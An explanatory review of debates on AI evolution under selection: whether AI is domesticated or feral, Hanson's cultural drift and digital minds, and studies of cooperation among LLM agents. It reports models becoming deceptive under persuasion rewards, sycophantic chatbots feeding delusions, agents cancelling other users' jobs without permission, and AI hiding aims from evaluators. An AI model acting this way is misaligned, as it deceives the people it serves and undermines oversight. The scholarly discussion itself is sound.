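This happened even when the developers had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. The audiences had presumably not asked for deception either, but rewarding persuasive messages produced it anyway. So competition can favour a trait that nobody chose. The lies helped the seller or the candidate and did nothing to keep the model running, so the models weren't selfish in the narrow sense. The experiment studied training under competitive pressure, and leaves open whether dishonest products would drive honest ones out of a real market with refunds and lawsuits.

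Buyers can also get what they want and be worse off for it. Heylighen thinks selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. But an assistant that agrees with everything will also agree with a delusion, and he cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people who then developed psychosis or killed themselves.

The comparison with aviation therefore holds best where customers can recognise a bad product and leave. It is less reassuring about flattery, which customers may enjoy, or about bad advice that sounds good.

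### The 2026 letters

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeding from ferality in nearly the same way as Boudry and Friederich, but they consider the comparison with farm animals falsely reassuring. Boudry answered them in an essay and then in a shorter letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). Müller and colleagues replied there in July.

Müller and colleagues warn that breeding AI for intelligence would help it escape control. Boudry responds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But Boudry and Friederich weaken this example in their own paper, where they write that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it was trained, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do.

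They also disagree about whether anyone is the breeder once a model is public. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so hobbyists, platforms and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Their different tastes produced many breeds, so he expects many selectors to make a single aggressive type less likely. If a company breeds an addictive chatbot, he blames the company, as one would blame a tobacco firm for its cigarettes.

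Boudry is right that breeding by many people is still breeding. But containment depends less on what most breeders select for than on how careless the least careful one is, because a single release may be enough to end it. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to combine with letting anyone download a model.

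According to the July reply, people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but a billion daily uses would trigger it about a thousand times a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that the risk exists but notes that dog breeders worked this way until very recently. They did, but unlike a hidden flaw in one dog, a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy.

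Deception would make inspection harder still, because an AI that understood how people were judging it might hide its selfish aims until nobody could stop it. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolves. A Darwinian account would need AIs to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry adds that moths with deceptive wing patterns left more descendants because the deception worked, whereas a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

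The charge of circularity is overstated. The organisms in Ofria's digital experiment evolved to pass his test without having any aims beforehand. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) likewise presents a model in which strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour apparent compliance, and alignment may erode once human control ends. Boudry can fairly say that nobody has yet shown this happening across generations of commercial AI, and that companies usually train deceptive behaviour out when they find it.

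### How near, and how bad

Both sides think an ecosystem regime would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks somebody will probably release some eventually, by accident or on purpose. They disagree mainly about how close such a regime is. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation, while Boudry thinks current techniques are not bringing us to the verge of uncontrolled evolution.

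Boudry and Müller and colleagues also differ on how bad feral AI would be. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs help to hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He acknowledges that human hunters drove some large animals to extinction, but answers that those animals had no allies as clever as the hunters. Müller and colleagues count the collapse of human society among the possible outcomes.

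They therefore invoke the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration and say that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry objects that this ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames similar reasoning for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which Covid caused far more often. His objection works better against the stronger rule than against the Rio wording, which covers only cost-effective measures. He accepts that a narrower principle against irreversible catastrophes may be reasonable. A ban on releasing self-replicating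 agents would give up few obvious benefits, which may be why both sides can support it.

AI systems have made working copies of themselves in controlled tests, which weakens any argument that relies on AI being unable to copy itself. These tests don't show that an ecosystem regime has begun. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* reports that AI systems still struggle to secure the lasting server access and money they would need outside the laboratory.

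A letter from two researchers in India proposes to replace guesses about nearness with an "evolvability risk assessment". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would have regulators examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
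- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or merging components
- whether rewards, market success or evasion of controls favour some variants
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud services, robots or other parts of the outside world

Developers of high-impact systems would keep records of each version's ancestry. They could not release a system that rented its own cloud computers or deployed itself unsupervised. They would have to be able to revoke any variant, and their systems would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance.

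With the checklist, evidence could settle the dispute, because a system might have four of the properties and lack the fifth. But its thresholds are still mostly prohibitions rather than measurements. Many ordinary AI agents already have a memory, a browser and some measure of success, and the letter doesn't specify how much of each property, or which combination, is too much.

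## The case that human culture is already drifting and digital minds could restore selection

Boudry and his critics disagree about how close AI is to escaping human control over its copying, but neither side wants that to happen. The economist Robin Hanson is more worried that human cultures now face too little natural selection, which he thinks is making their norms worse. He thinks the most likely remedy is a crowded, competitive economy of digital minds, by which he means human-level AIs and "ems", his term for uploaded human minds.

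### Norms that people can only change together

Anyone can try a new recipe or a new way of sending invoices, and others will copy it if it works. Norms about marriage, status or education are harder to test, because people punish those who break them. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson gives the example of paying people for their organs. Almost every country except Iran forbids this, so if the ban is a mistake, other countries have only Iran to learn from.

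Hanson argues that such norms improve mainly through selection among whole cultures, as those with better norms grow or attract imitators and those with worse norms shrink or disappear.

Hanson compares cultures to species. Members of a species must share certain features to mate, so these features can't vary much within it. They improve when some species split and multiply while others die out. Hanson cites research suggesting that this kind of selection matters a great deal, because more of today's life descends from species in fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, which hold many small species, than from those in large continuous ones. He says industries with many small firms similarly innovate more than industries with a few big ones, even though ideas spread more easily within a big firm. When the interviewer asked how large the effect was in biology, Hanson could say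 only that it was substantial.

The interviewer also objected that cultures have no clear borders. The finance departments of two companies may have more in common with each other than with the engineers at their own companies. Hanson answers by taking each behaviour separately and asking how large a group enforces it, whether a family, a firm, a nation or most of the world. This is reasonable, but it narrows his claim to norms that very large groups enforce. It also makes cultures harder to count, since a person may belong to one group for marriage customs and another for working hours.

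### What has changed since 1700

According to Hanson, cultures can keep up with their circumstances if there are many of them, failing ones disappear quickly, circumstances change slowly, and cultures don't change much for unrelated reasons.

He thinks all this was true in 1700. Most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each with about a thousand people. War, famine and disease were common, so a village that adopted a harmful custom might soon lose its land to its neighbours. The world economy had been doubling about once every thousand years, and people mostly tried to live as their parents had.

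*Our Big Oops*, Hanson's short statement of the argument, describes how each of these conditions has worsened. Governments merged the peasant communities into a few hundred national cultures, and the world's elites later merged into a single culture. Cultures hardly ever die now, because most people are healthy, at peace and far from starvation. The economy doubles about every twenty years, about fifty times faster than before.

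People have also come to admire activists who change values on purpose. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, from October 2026, Hanson suggests that artists, philosophers and politicians embraced innovation because it had worked so well in science and business. But a change in how people marry takes much longer to test than a new bridge, and the person who wants the change may not live to see the result.

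The decline in variety is hard to measure. The interviewer pointed out that religious and conservative people still tend to have more children, so some differences that matter for selection remain. Hanson replied that even ten distinct cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands. He doesn't count differences in food, festivals or films, which have little effect on whether a culture lasts. He is probably right that there are fewer independent cultures than in 1700, but his figures are rough guesses.

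Hanson concludes that shared norms may be moving away from what keeps a culture going. Some of this movement may be random, and some may be a predictable return to older human tendencies, because the pressures that turned foragers into farmers have weakened. He thinks this return could explain why people now have more leisure, travel and democracy, less war, religion and self-control, and fewer children. In the Price equation, such a steady return would be biased transmission, with selection too weak to reverse it.

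### Falling fertility as evidence

Hanson's main evidence is that people are having fewer children. In the United Nations' 2024 projections, the world average is about 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself. The economics writer James Pethokoukis reports that people worldwide are probably already having too few children to keep the population constant in the long run. He quotes the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick as saying that this has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics.

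The world's population is still growing because earlier generations were large and people live longer. Hanson says annual births peaked in 2016 and expects the population to start falling in about thirty years. The United Nations expects the population to peak later, in the 2080s.

A few religious groups that keep apart from the rest of society are growing fast. The Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, have been doubling in number about every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would become eight billion in a little under three centuries. Hanson thinks Christians took over the Roman Empire in much the same way. He thinks differences in fertility are the main form of selection still operating among cultures, though they take centuries to have much effect.

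But these groups also lose members to the societies around them. The interviewer suggested that modern societies could perhaps survive by continuing to recruit the children of religious families. European cities had more deaths than births for centuries, and survived because people kept moving in from the countryside. Hanson replied that this works only while there is a large, attractive society to join, and that once that society had declined, people who left the Amish would have no such place to go. However, his forecast assumes that the Amish would have as many children as a majority as they do now, when they can use the hospitals and markets of the society around them.

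Falling fertility supports part of Hanson's argument, because it shows that widely shared norms can reduce how many children people have for generations without selection correcting them. It gives weaker support to his explanation, partly because French families began to shrink in the late eighteenth century, long before the world's elites shared a single culture and before the enthusiasm for changing values that Hanson dates to around 1900.

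Falling fertility also has economic explanations. Lower child mortality, longer schooling and better-paid work for women make large families less necessary or more costly in any culture. Hanson attributes the decline to about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a lot of attention, and he finds it puzzling that they all lower fertility. Shared economic changes could explain that without any breakdown in cultural evolution, although norms may still have determined how far fertility fell.

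Fertility is also only one trait. Hanson's other examples include mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and excessive spending on medicine and education. It is harder to show that these threaten a culture's survival, and some of them are matters of political opinion. Hanson lists trends that already worry him, but a fair test of the general claim would require choosing many shared norms in advance and checking how many had become more harmful.

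### Drift or selection?

Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, thinks Hanson has misidentified the cause. In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he argues that low-fertility norms are spreading because selection favours them. He calls units of culture "memes" and notes that they need some of the same resources as children. Studying or campaigning may help an idea reach more people, but it leaves less time for raising a family.

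People now learn mostly from strangers rather than relatives, so an idea can keep gaining followers even if it leaves them childless. Tyler compares some ideas to parasites that sterilise their hosts and use the hosts' resources to spread.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "drift". In the strict sense, drift is change by chance, and Tyler objects that fertility hasn't fallen by chance. Hanson uses the word in its everyday sense, as when a log drifts down a river, and agrees that the movement may have a direction.

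Tyler's account fits the evidence better in one respect. If norms about family size were drifting at random, they should have risen in some countries and fallen in others, but they have fallen in most of the world. Biased transmission or economic change could also produce that pattern, so it doesn't prove that the ideas are parasites.

The two views also have different implications for the remedy. Stronger selection would help if Hanson is right, but if Tyler is right, the effect depends on what is under selection. More competition among ideas for attention could reduce fertility further, while more competition among separate communities could raise it. The Amish seem to benefit from competition among communities. Hanson notes that they avoid cars and telephones partly to limit contact with outsiders, which would also limit the spread of outsiders' ideas.

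Some of Hanson's readers object that people can now correct mistakes without cultures having to die. Scientists can breed better crops and develop vaccines, so a society doesn't have to starve or fall ill before it changes its ways. Perhaps people could also notice and change harmful norms.

Hanson accepts that managing cultural evolution deliberately is possible in principle, and in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026) he writes that it might be better than reviving blind selection. But he doubts that existing governments could do it. China's leaders, for example, know that low fertility is a problem and have unusual power over their society, but he thinks their measures are far too small.

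Hanson would prefer futarchy, his proposal for a government that uses betting markets to predict which policies will best achieve an agreed goal. Voters would still have to tolerate policies that changed their culture, and he expects many to refuse.

### How much innovation is left

Hanson expects a falling population to bring innovation almost to a halt. He estimates how soon in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, where he assumes that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. In his model, the economy grows for another thirty years and then shrinks at a constant rate forever. He then asks how much output, and therefore innovation, the shrinking economy could still produce.

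Imagine two economies that start at the same size. One halves every H years. Its output over all future time is finite, and equals H / ln 2 years of output at the starting level. The other doubles every D years, and over T years it produces D × (2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2. The two totals are equal when:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If women have 1.48 children on average, the population halves in about 60 years, and Hanson assumes that the economy shrinks at the same rate. The decline would then produce about as much innovation as 43 years at the recent pace. Adding the thirty years of growth before it brings the total to 73 years' worth, though this innovation would take much longer to arrive. The total would be 58 years' worth if the halving time were 30 years, and 92 if it were 120.

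The middle estimate rises from 73 years to just over 100 if growth lasts until the 2080s, when the United Nations expects the population to peak.

Hanson gives further reasons for pessimism in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. A smaller economy gains less from large-scale production, its workers are older, and its firms are more likely to patch old systems than to replace them. The economist Charles Jones, whose models Hanson uses, doubts that better education could make up the difference. He says in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business that one highly educated person could hardly replace a billion people, some of whom would have been great scientists.

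But Jones has also written that his results are "not a forecast". *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a later essay by Hanson's interviewer, quotes this along with a discussion in which Boyd and Richerson disagree with Hanson. Boyd argues that universities and laboratories have made technical progress less dependent on the number of people. He adds that extra people bring diminishing returns when a model accounts for how long complicated skills take to learn. On this view, a fall from ten billion people would matter much less than a fall to 100,000. Hanson thinks Boyd overlooks the relevant economics.

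AI could overturn the forecast, because machines could replace the missing workers and researchers. Hanson has acknowledged this but thought that human-level AI would probably not arrive in time. AI has advanced so quickly that this judgment is now the least convincing part of his forecast. Even if AI keeps innovation going, its arrival alone wouldn't show that shared norms had improved.

### What digital minds would change

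Hanson expects human-level AIs to take their norms and values from the culture around them, as people do, so in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he asks whether their cultures would drift too.

He is most confident that selection would be stronger. If a digital mind earns $20 an hour and its computer and electricity cost $2 an hour, each additional copy brings in $18 an hour in profit, so owners keep making copies. As more minds compete for the same work, wages fall until they barely cover the $2. Human wages can stay well above subsistence for long periods because children take many years to raise. But if the law allowed it, digital minds could multiply faster than the economy grows, and their wages would soon fall to subsistence.

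Hanson thinks digital minds would be about as vulnerable to poverty, disease and war as people were several centuries ago. Disease may be a poor comparison, since software can be restored from a backup. But a mind that couldn't pay for its computer would stop running, and that would be enough for selection to occur.

Hanson is less sure about variety. Cheap travel and communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, as they have pushed people. But the change from human to digital workers would require many new customs, and different groups might choose different ones.

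He sees no reason to expect less internal drift. Minds that learned from us might be just as fond of activists who change values for reasons unrelated to survival. Their economy might also double every few months, so their norms would have to adapt much faster than ours.

Strong selection among individual minds may not correct the norms they share. Suppose every mind in an economy spends a tenth of its income on a useless display of status and refuses to trade with any mind that doesn't. The norm wastes resources, but a mind that abandons it goes bankrupt. Competition could remove the norm only if a separate group existed without it. If most minds were copies of a dozen models, very few such groups might exist. Hanson admits in the interview that poverty would improve only one of his four conditions, and that this might not be enough.

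Tyler's argument raises a further doubt, because digital minds would presumably learn from one another very quickly, and an idea could spread among them even if it harmed the minds that adopted it. Low wages would eliminate those minds sooner, but the idea might spread to new ones before that happened.

### Markets and AI cultures

Hanson hopes that markets will supply the missing selection. He would like profit-seeking firms to run more of human life, including some governments and even the raising of children. A firm that could profit from raising children would have a reason to ignore expensive parenting norms and see what happened. He knows that most people hate the idea. One version, in which firms would sell the children at eighteen, is illegal.

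*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* observes that people seem much less opposed to letting markets control AIs. Firms could try different cultures for their AIs and expand the profitable ones. The piece suggests that this might be enough to end cultural drift, as long as people don't love AIs enough to shield them from competition or fear them enough to forbid them to develop their own cultures.

A commenter on that post complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. It can mean that a culture is good at spreading itself, that it helps its members have children, or that an AI is good at earning money for its owner. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another. Rich market economies, for example, have some of the lowest birth rates in the world. Markets might therefore produce AI cultures that grow quickly while human families continue to shrink.

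Hanson also objects to keeping AI closely tied to human values. He argues that if human culture is in decline, AIs that must follow it will decline too, and he calls this a neglected downside of AI safety work. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he adds the moral objection that keeping digital minds servile looks a lot like slavery. Parents influence their children but let them change the culture when they grow up, and he thinks digital minds deserve the same freedom.

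This treats AIs as our descendants, which Tyler also disputes. AIs may inherit human ideas, but they won't inherit human genes unless people work to preserve those genes. He sees no evolutionary mistake in one lineage resisting replacement by another. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, responds to the related charge that people fear AIs merely for being different. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he grants a tension with liberal ideals of tolerance but questions whether fear of something powerful and uncontrolled is always the bad kind of intolerance.

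The moral objection is strongest for ems, or for AIs that can suffer and want to live differently. The practical objection depends on how much freedom AIs would need. For example, their owners could let them experiment with ways of organising work while forbidding fraud and violence. Hanson would probably consider this too restrictive if it stopped AI cultures from developing different basic values.

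### Adaptive for whom?

Hanson expects the cultures of digital minds to dominate the world quickly. He finds it inexplicable that some people think these minds would then exterminate humans, and argues that farmers never exterminated all foragers and that industrial societies still have farmers. One reader replied that foragers survived mainly in places farmers couldn't reach or didn't want. People also need land and energy that digital minds could use, so humans might lose out even if no one wanted to harm them.

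*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, citizens and audiences. Once AIs fill these roles better, institutions can grow without keeping people well off, and those that insist on employing people will lose to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues regard the resulting loss of human influence as a catastrophe that may be irreversible. Hanson regards the same change as a repair. He wants competition to shape the cultures of digital minds, even if those cultures come to dominate ours.

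A LessWrong post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection among cultures is working as it should if the Amish replace modern liberal societies. Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans had reason to regret the loss of theirs. So restoring selection can't be the whole aim, because it also matters what selection would preserve.

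In *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, Hanson argues that values other than survival will last only as part of a culture that survives, though he doesn't think survival should be our only value. His argument holds over a long enough period, but it leaves open how much competition is necessary. Some values that drain resources could last a very long time in a society with plenty to spare, while a society at subsistence might have to give them up almost immediately.

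Hanson most wants to save open intellectual inquiry, which he expects the Amish and Haredim to neglect. When asked whether capitalism would preserve it, he said he was not convinced.

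## The case that competition produces cooperation and familiar values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful than Hanson that competition would preserve what people value, because he thinks competition created much of it. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he asked whether human values could survive in a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs.

The pessimistic view, which Millidge takes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, is that competition eliminates kindness and play until only identical agents remain, all maximising their power and the number of their copies. Bostrom's view is similar.

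Millidge objects that plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no perfect plankton has replaced all the others. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so becoming better at one thing usually makes it worse at another. When a species becomes very common, other species do well by specialising against it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's success depends on how common it is.

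Plankton presumably have no values, as Millidge admits, so they show only that competition needn't make everything alike. His argument about values draws on people and other social animals. People who work together can defeat people who fight alone, so competition favors traits that hold a group together. Affection leads us to help friends, who later help us. Anger at cheats leads us to punish them, which discourages cheating. Even envy may be useful if it stops one person from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Curiosity and play help an animal discover things it would otherwise miss.

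Many mammals have similar drives. Human societies also developed ideas such as honour, charity and justice, which people can teach their children. Language models learn these ideas from human writing, so Millidge expects AIs to start with a good understanding of them.

He values slack less than Bostrom does. He argues that most ways of moving away from what works are bad, so creatures freed from competition tend to drift into strange behaviour that they don't value either.

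### Conditions that AIs may not meet

Cooperation doesn't evolve everywhere. Millidge lists several conditions that made it worthwhile for people, and AIs might not meet all of them:

- Agents have roughly equal power. Weak agents can band together against a strong one, unless it is stronger than all of them combined.
- They can gain from trade. People want many different things, which leaves room for bargains. An AI that cared only about paper clips would have less to offer one that cared only about staplers.
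- They meet repeatedly, and remember. AIs could keep better records than people do, though an AI that could start again under a new name might escape a bad reputation.
- They can communicate. AIs may be far better at this than people, if they can pass their internal states directly to one another.
- They are able to cheat. Much of morality exists to discourage lying and stealing. If AIs could read each other's minds, they might cooperate perfectly and have no use for honesty as a value.
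- They have limited computing power. "Do not steal" saves people from working out the consequences of every possible theft. An AI that could cheaply calculate when theft would pay wouldn't need the rule.

AIs might also merge with one another, in which case it would be unclear who was cooperating with whom.

A large gap in power could end cooperation, while perfect monitoring or unlimited calculation could leave cooperation intact but remove the values that support it among people. An AI civilisation might therefore be peaceful and productive without much that we would recognise as kindness.

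### Cooperation that leaves people out

One commenter on the published transcript raised the more basic objection that a society of machines might have trust, reputations and alliances, but that there is no good reason to expect those alliances to include people, or even machines capable of experience. The commenter compared such machines to corporations, which can make and keep agreements, but said a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another commenter pointed out that people learned to cooperate with others of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

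Someone who appears to be Millidge accepts the point in a reply, writing that cooperation may be common but "doesn't have to involve humans". This is a large concession because it leaves open whether AIs would cooperate with humans, which is the question that matters most to us. Hendrycks, for similar reasons, doubts that altruism among AIs would extend to people.

To include people, Millidge tentatively suggests that developers align as many AIs as possible, so that the well-behaved ones outnumber the others and can restrain them. These AIs wouldn't need identical values, as long as their values overlapped in ways that were good for people. He also hopes that devices linking brains to computers will let people take part in AI society directly.

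Another commenter questioned whether the AIs' cooperation would be the kind we care about. People drop a habit, such as using a certain kind of calendar, as soon as they find something better. An AI that had learned to cooperate because it was useful could stop just as easily. Human friendship lasts better because evolution made us care about friends for their own sake. For competition to produce familiar values, as Millidge argues it would, AIs would need motives that persist even when they no longer bring any benefit, and a clever AI might compete well without them.

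### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Kin selection could produce much stronger cooperation among AIs than among people. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping a relative when r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b is the recipient's reproductive gain and c is the helper's reproductive loss. For full siblings r is one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss, while for exact copies r is 1 and the gain only has to exceed the loss.

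Suppose a digital mind can give up 10 hours of computing time so that another gains 15. Between siblings, that gain counts for only 7.5 hours, less than the 10 given up, but between exact copies it counts for all 15. By the same reasoning, selection could favour a copy that deleted itself to save two others.

In Hamilton's rule, r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's heritable disposition. If every AI in a market were the same copy, selection would have no differences to act on, and one copy's sacrifice for another wouldn't make that disposition more common. Copies may also diverge once they have different owners, instructions and memories. The argument that selection favors self-sacrifice is therefore strongest when a group of near-identical copies competes against groups that differ from it.

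Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argues that selection among emulations, the uploaded human minds that Hanson calls ems, would favour superorganisms. These are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a seminar that year, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

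Much of a superorganism's advantage would come from easy copying. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, who summarise the paper on LessWrong, note that a group could duplicate its members and preserve those with useful traits. A superorganism could find one capable and loyal member and make a thousand copies, whereas an army has to recruit and train each soldier and can't be sure of anyone's loyalty.

A pharaoh who wanted to conquer distant land had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh instead. Millidge points out that an AI could send a copy of itself. If this kind of disloyalty is what has kept organisations from growing indefinitely, AI groups could become much larger than any human empire. They would still have to guard against something like cancer, in which one copy starts reproducing for its own benefit.

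But the same loyalty would be dangerous for everyone outside the group. Shulman warned that superorganisms could increase the risk of overriding human values, because they would be more capable and better coordinated. They would also make the equal power Millidge hopes for less likely, since a million copies acting as one would be more like a single member of a coalition than a million separate ones.

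### What AI agents do when they have to share

Hamilton's rule predicts what selection would favour over many generations, but it is little help in predicting how today's AIs treat each other, particularly when they work for different people.

Strangers can also cooperate through reputation, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out that self-interested agents who never meet the same partner twice have no other reason to cooperate. A simple model gives a condition much like Hamilton's: q × b > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. If help costs the donor 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, donors must know the record more than a third of the time. Even then, people who help everyone, including cheats, can gradually allow cheats to return. Stable norms must also let people refuse to help a cheat without damaging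 their own reputations.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models could develop such norms. Its models are now very old, but the design is still useful. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. Over 12 rounds they met in random pairs, never twice with the same partner. In each pair, one agent chose how much to give, and the other received double that amount. The donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

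The six richest agents then survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each model.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations in three of the five runs. Average donations in the first generation were between 50% and 54% in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o agents grew slightly poorer over the generations in all five runs. Several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved for a while and then collapsed.

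When agents could also spend their wealth to punish others, the Claude agents did somewhat better, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and lost much of their wealth. Millidge counts anger at cheats as a support for cooperation, but it can evidently also make a group much poorer.

The agents faced the same rules and the same selection, so the different results must come partly from the models' initial dispositions. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The trends may therefore have come from biased transmission rather than selection, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out. Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random in one version of their market experiment partly to address this problem.

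*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used much more recent models and more realistic tasks. It compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings and food orders. The study did not include selection between generations.

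The teams did worse in all four settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, but the budget was too small to run every job. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when its members could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Larger teams also had a larger share of idle members. In teams of four GPT-5.6-sol agents, 82% of the agents did something during the night, compared with 25% in teams of sixteen.

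Some agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. The GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 about 0.6 times, and Opus 5 never. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An operator who kept the best-scoring teams might therefore end up selecting for agents that override other people's wishes.

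Many of the other failures looked more like poor organisation than selfishness. In the group bookings, agents often committed to an order before reading a message about what another user wanted. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% met the request if checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

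These remedies are encouraging, but someone has to be able to impose them. Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared spaces that arise on their own may have no leader or common rules.

Similarity between agents can make coordination harder. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads and warned them that others might follow the same routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

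To work well together, copies that share a common interest therefore also need a way to take different roles, which social insects have and these agents lacked.

### When helping people could pay

Cooperation among AIs gives them no particular reason to help people. Lo and Zhao look for such a reason in a mathematical model of human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. They first point out that if helpful AIs make people richer, and people then buy more computers for all AIs, the selfish ones gain as much as the helpful ones without giving anything up. Selection favours helpfulness only if people direct some of their support to the AIs that helped them.

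In the model, a lineage is a set of AI instances that share a policy, and often the same software and infrastructure. In each generation, an instance either uses all its resources to make more copies or uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people instead. With probability p, a failure hits all the instances at once. People then restore some of them, preferring those that have been helpful.

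Helpfulness acts as insurance. Growth compounds across generations, so one near-total loss can cancel the gains of many good generations. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, serving people uses 10% of an instance's resources, people identify the helpful instances perfectly, and AIs can't repair themselves. Under these assumptions, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a fifth of its instances serving people. It grows 2% less in an ordinary generation than a lineage with no instances serving people, but that lineage dies out at the first failure.

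When people provide only repairs, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/k − (1 − p)(a/h)/k

Here s is the probability that people judge an instance correctly, and k = 2s − 1 measures how strongly they favour helpful instances over selfish ones. AIs' capacity to repair themselves is a, and people's capacity to repair them is h. The share is 0 if the formula gives a number below 0, and 1 if it gives a number above 1. The value of the insurance is p/c. The other terms subtract the help that selfish instances receive by mistake and the protection that AIs can provide for themselves.

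In the example, the favoured share falls from 20% to about 15% if people judge correctly 95% of the time. It falls to 4% if the AIs also have a tenth of people's repair capacity. Once the AIs have about a fifth of that capacity, selection favours no helpfulness, however good people's judgement is. Selection also favours none if people judge correctly less than about 86% of the time, even when the AIs depend on them completely.

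Rewards in ordinary times can do much better. If people give the instances they favour a reward worth a fraction B of their normal output, selection favours every instance being helpful when k × B ≥ c. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with k, which reflects how accurately people judge, in place of relatedness. If people are right 90% of the time, k is 0.8, so a reward worth 15% of normal output makes k × B equal to 12%, enough to offset a 10% loss from helping.

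Lo and Zhao then show how the arrangement could break down. AIs might spend resources on repairing themselves, and once self-repair protected them more than serving people did, selection would favor self-repair alone. AIs might also become so numerous that each received too little human help. Or people might stop checking. Checking takes effort, while the benefits of helpful AIs reach everyone, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

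Selection may also favour too little helpfulness to keep people alive. The model assumes that selfish AI activity harms people and that the harm grows as AIs become more numerous. If AIs can grow without people, the human population can die out even while selection favours a few helpful acts. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations, which differed only in when the failures happened, people secured lasting growth within ten human generations. If AIs can't repair themselves at all, a declining human population also weakens them, and they can't drive people to extinction in the model.

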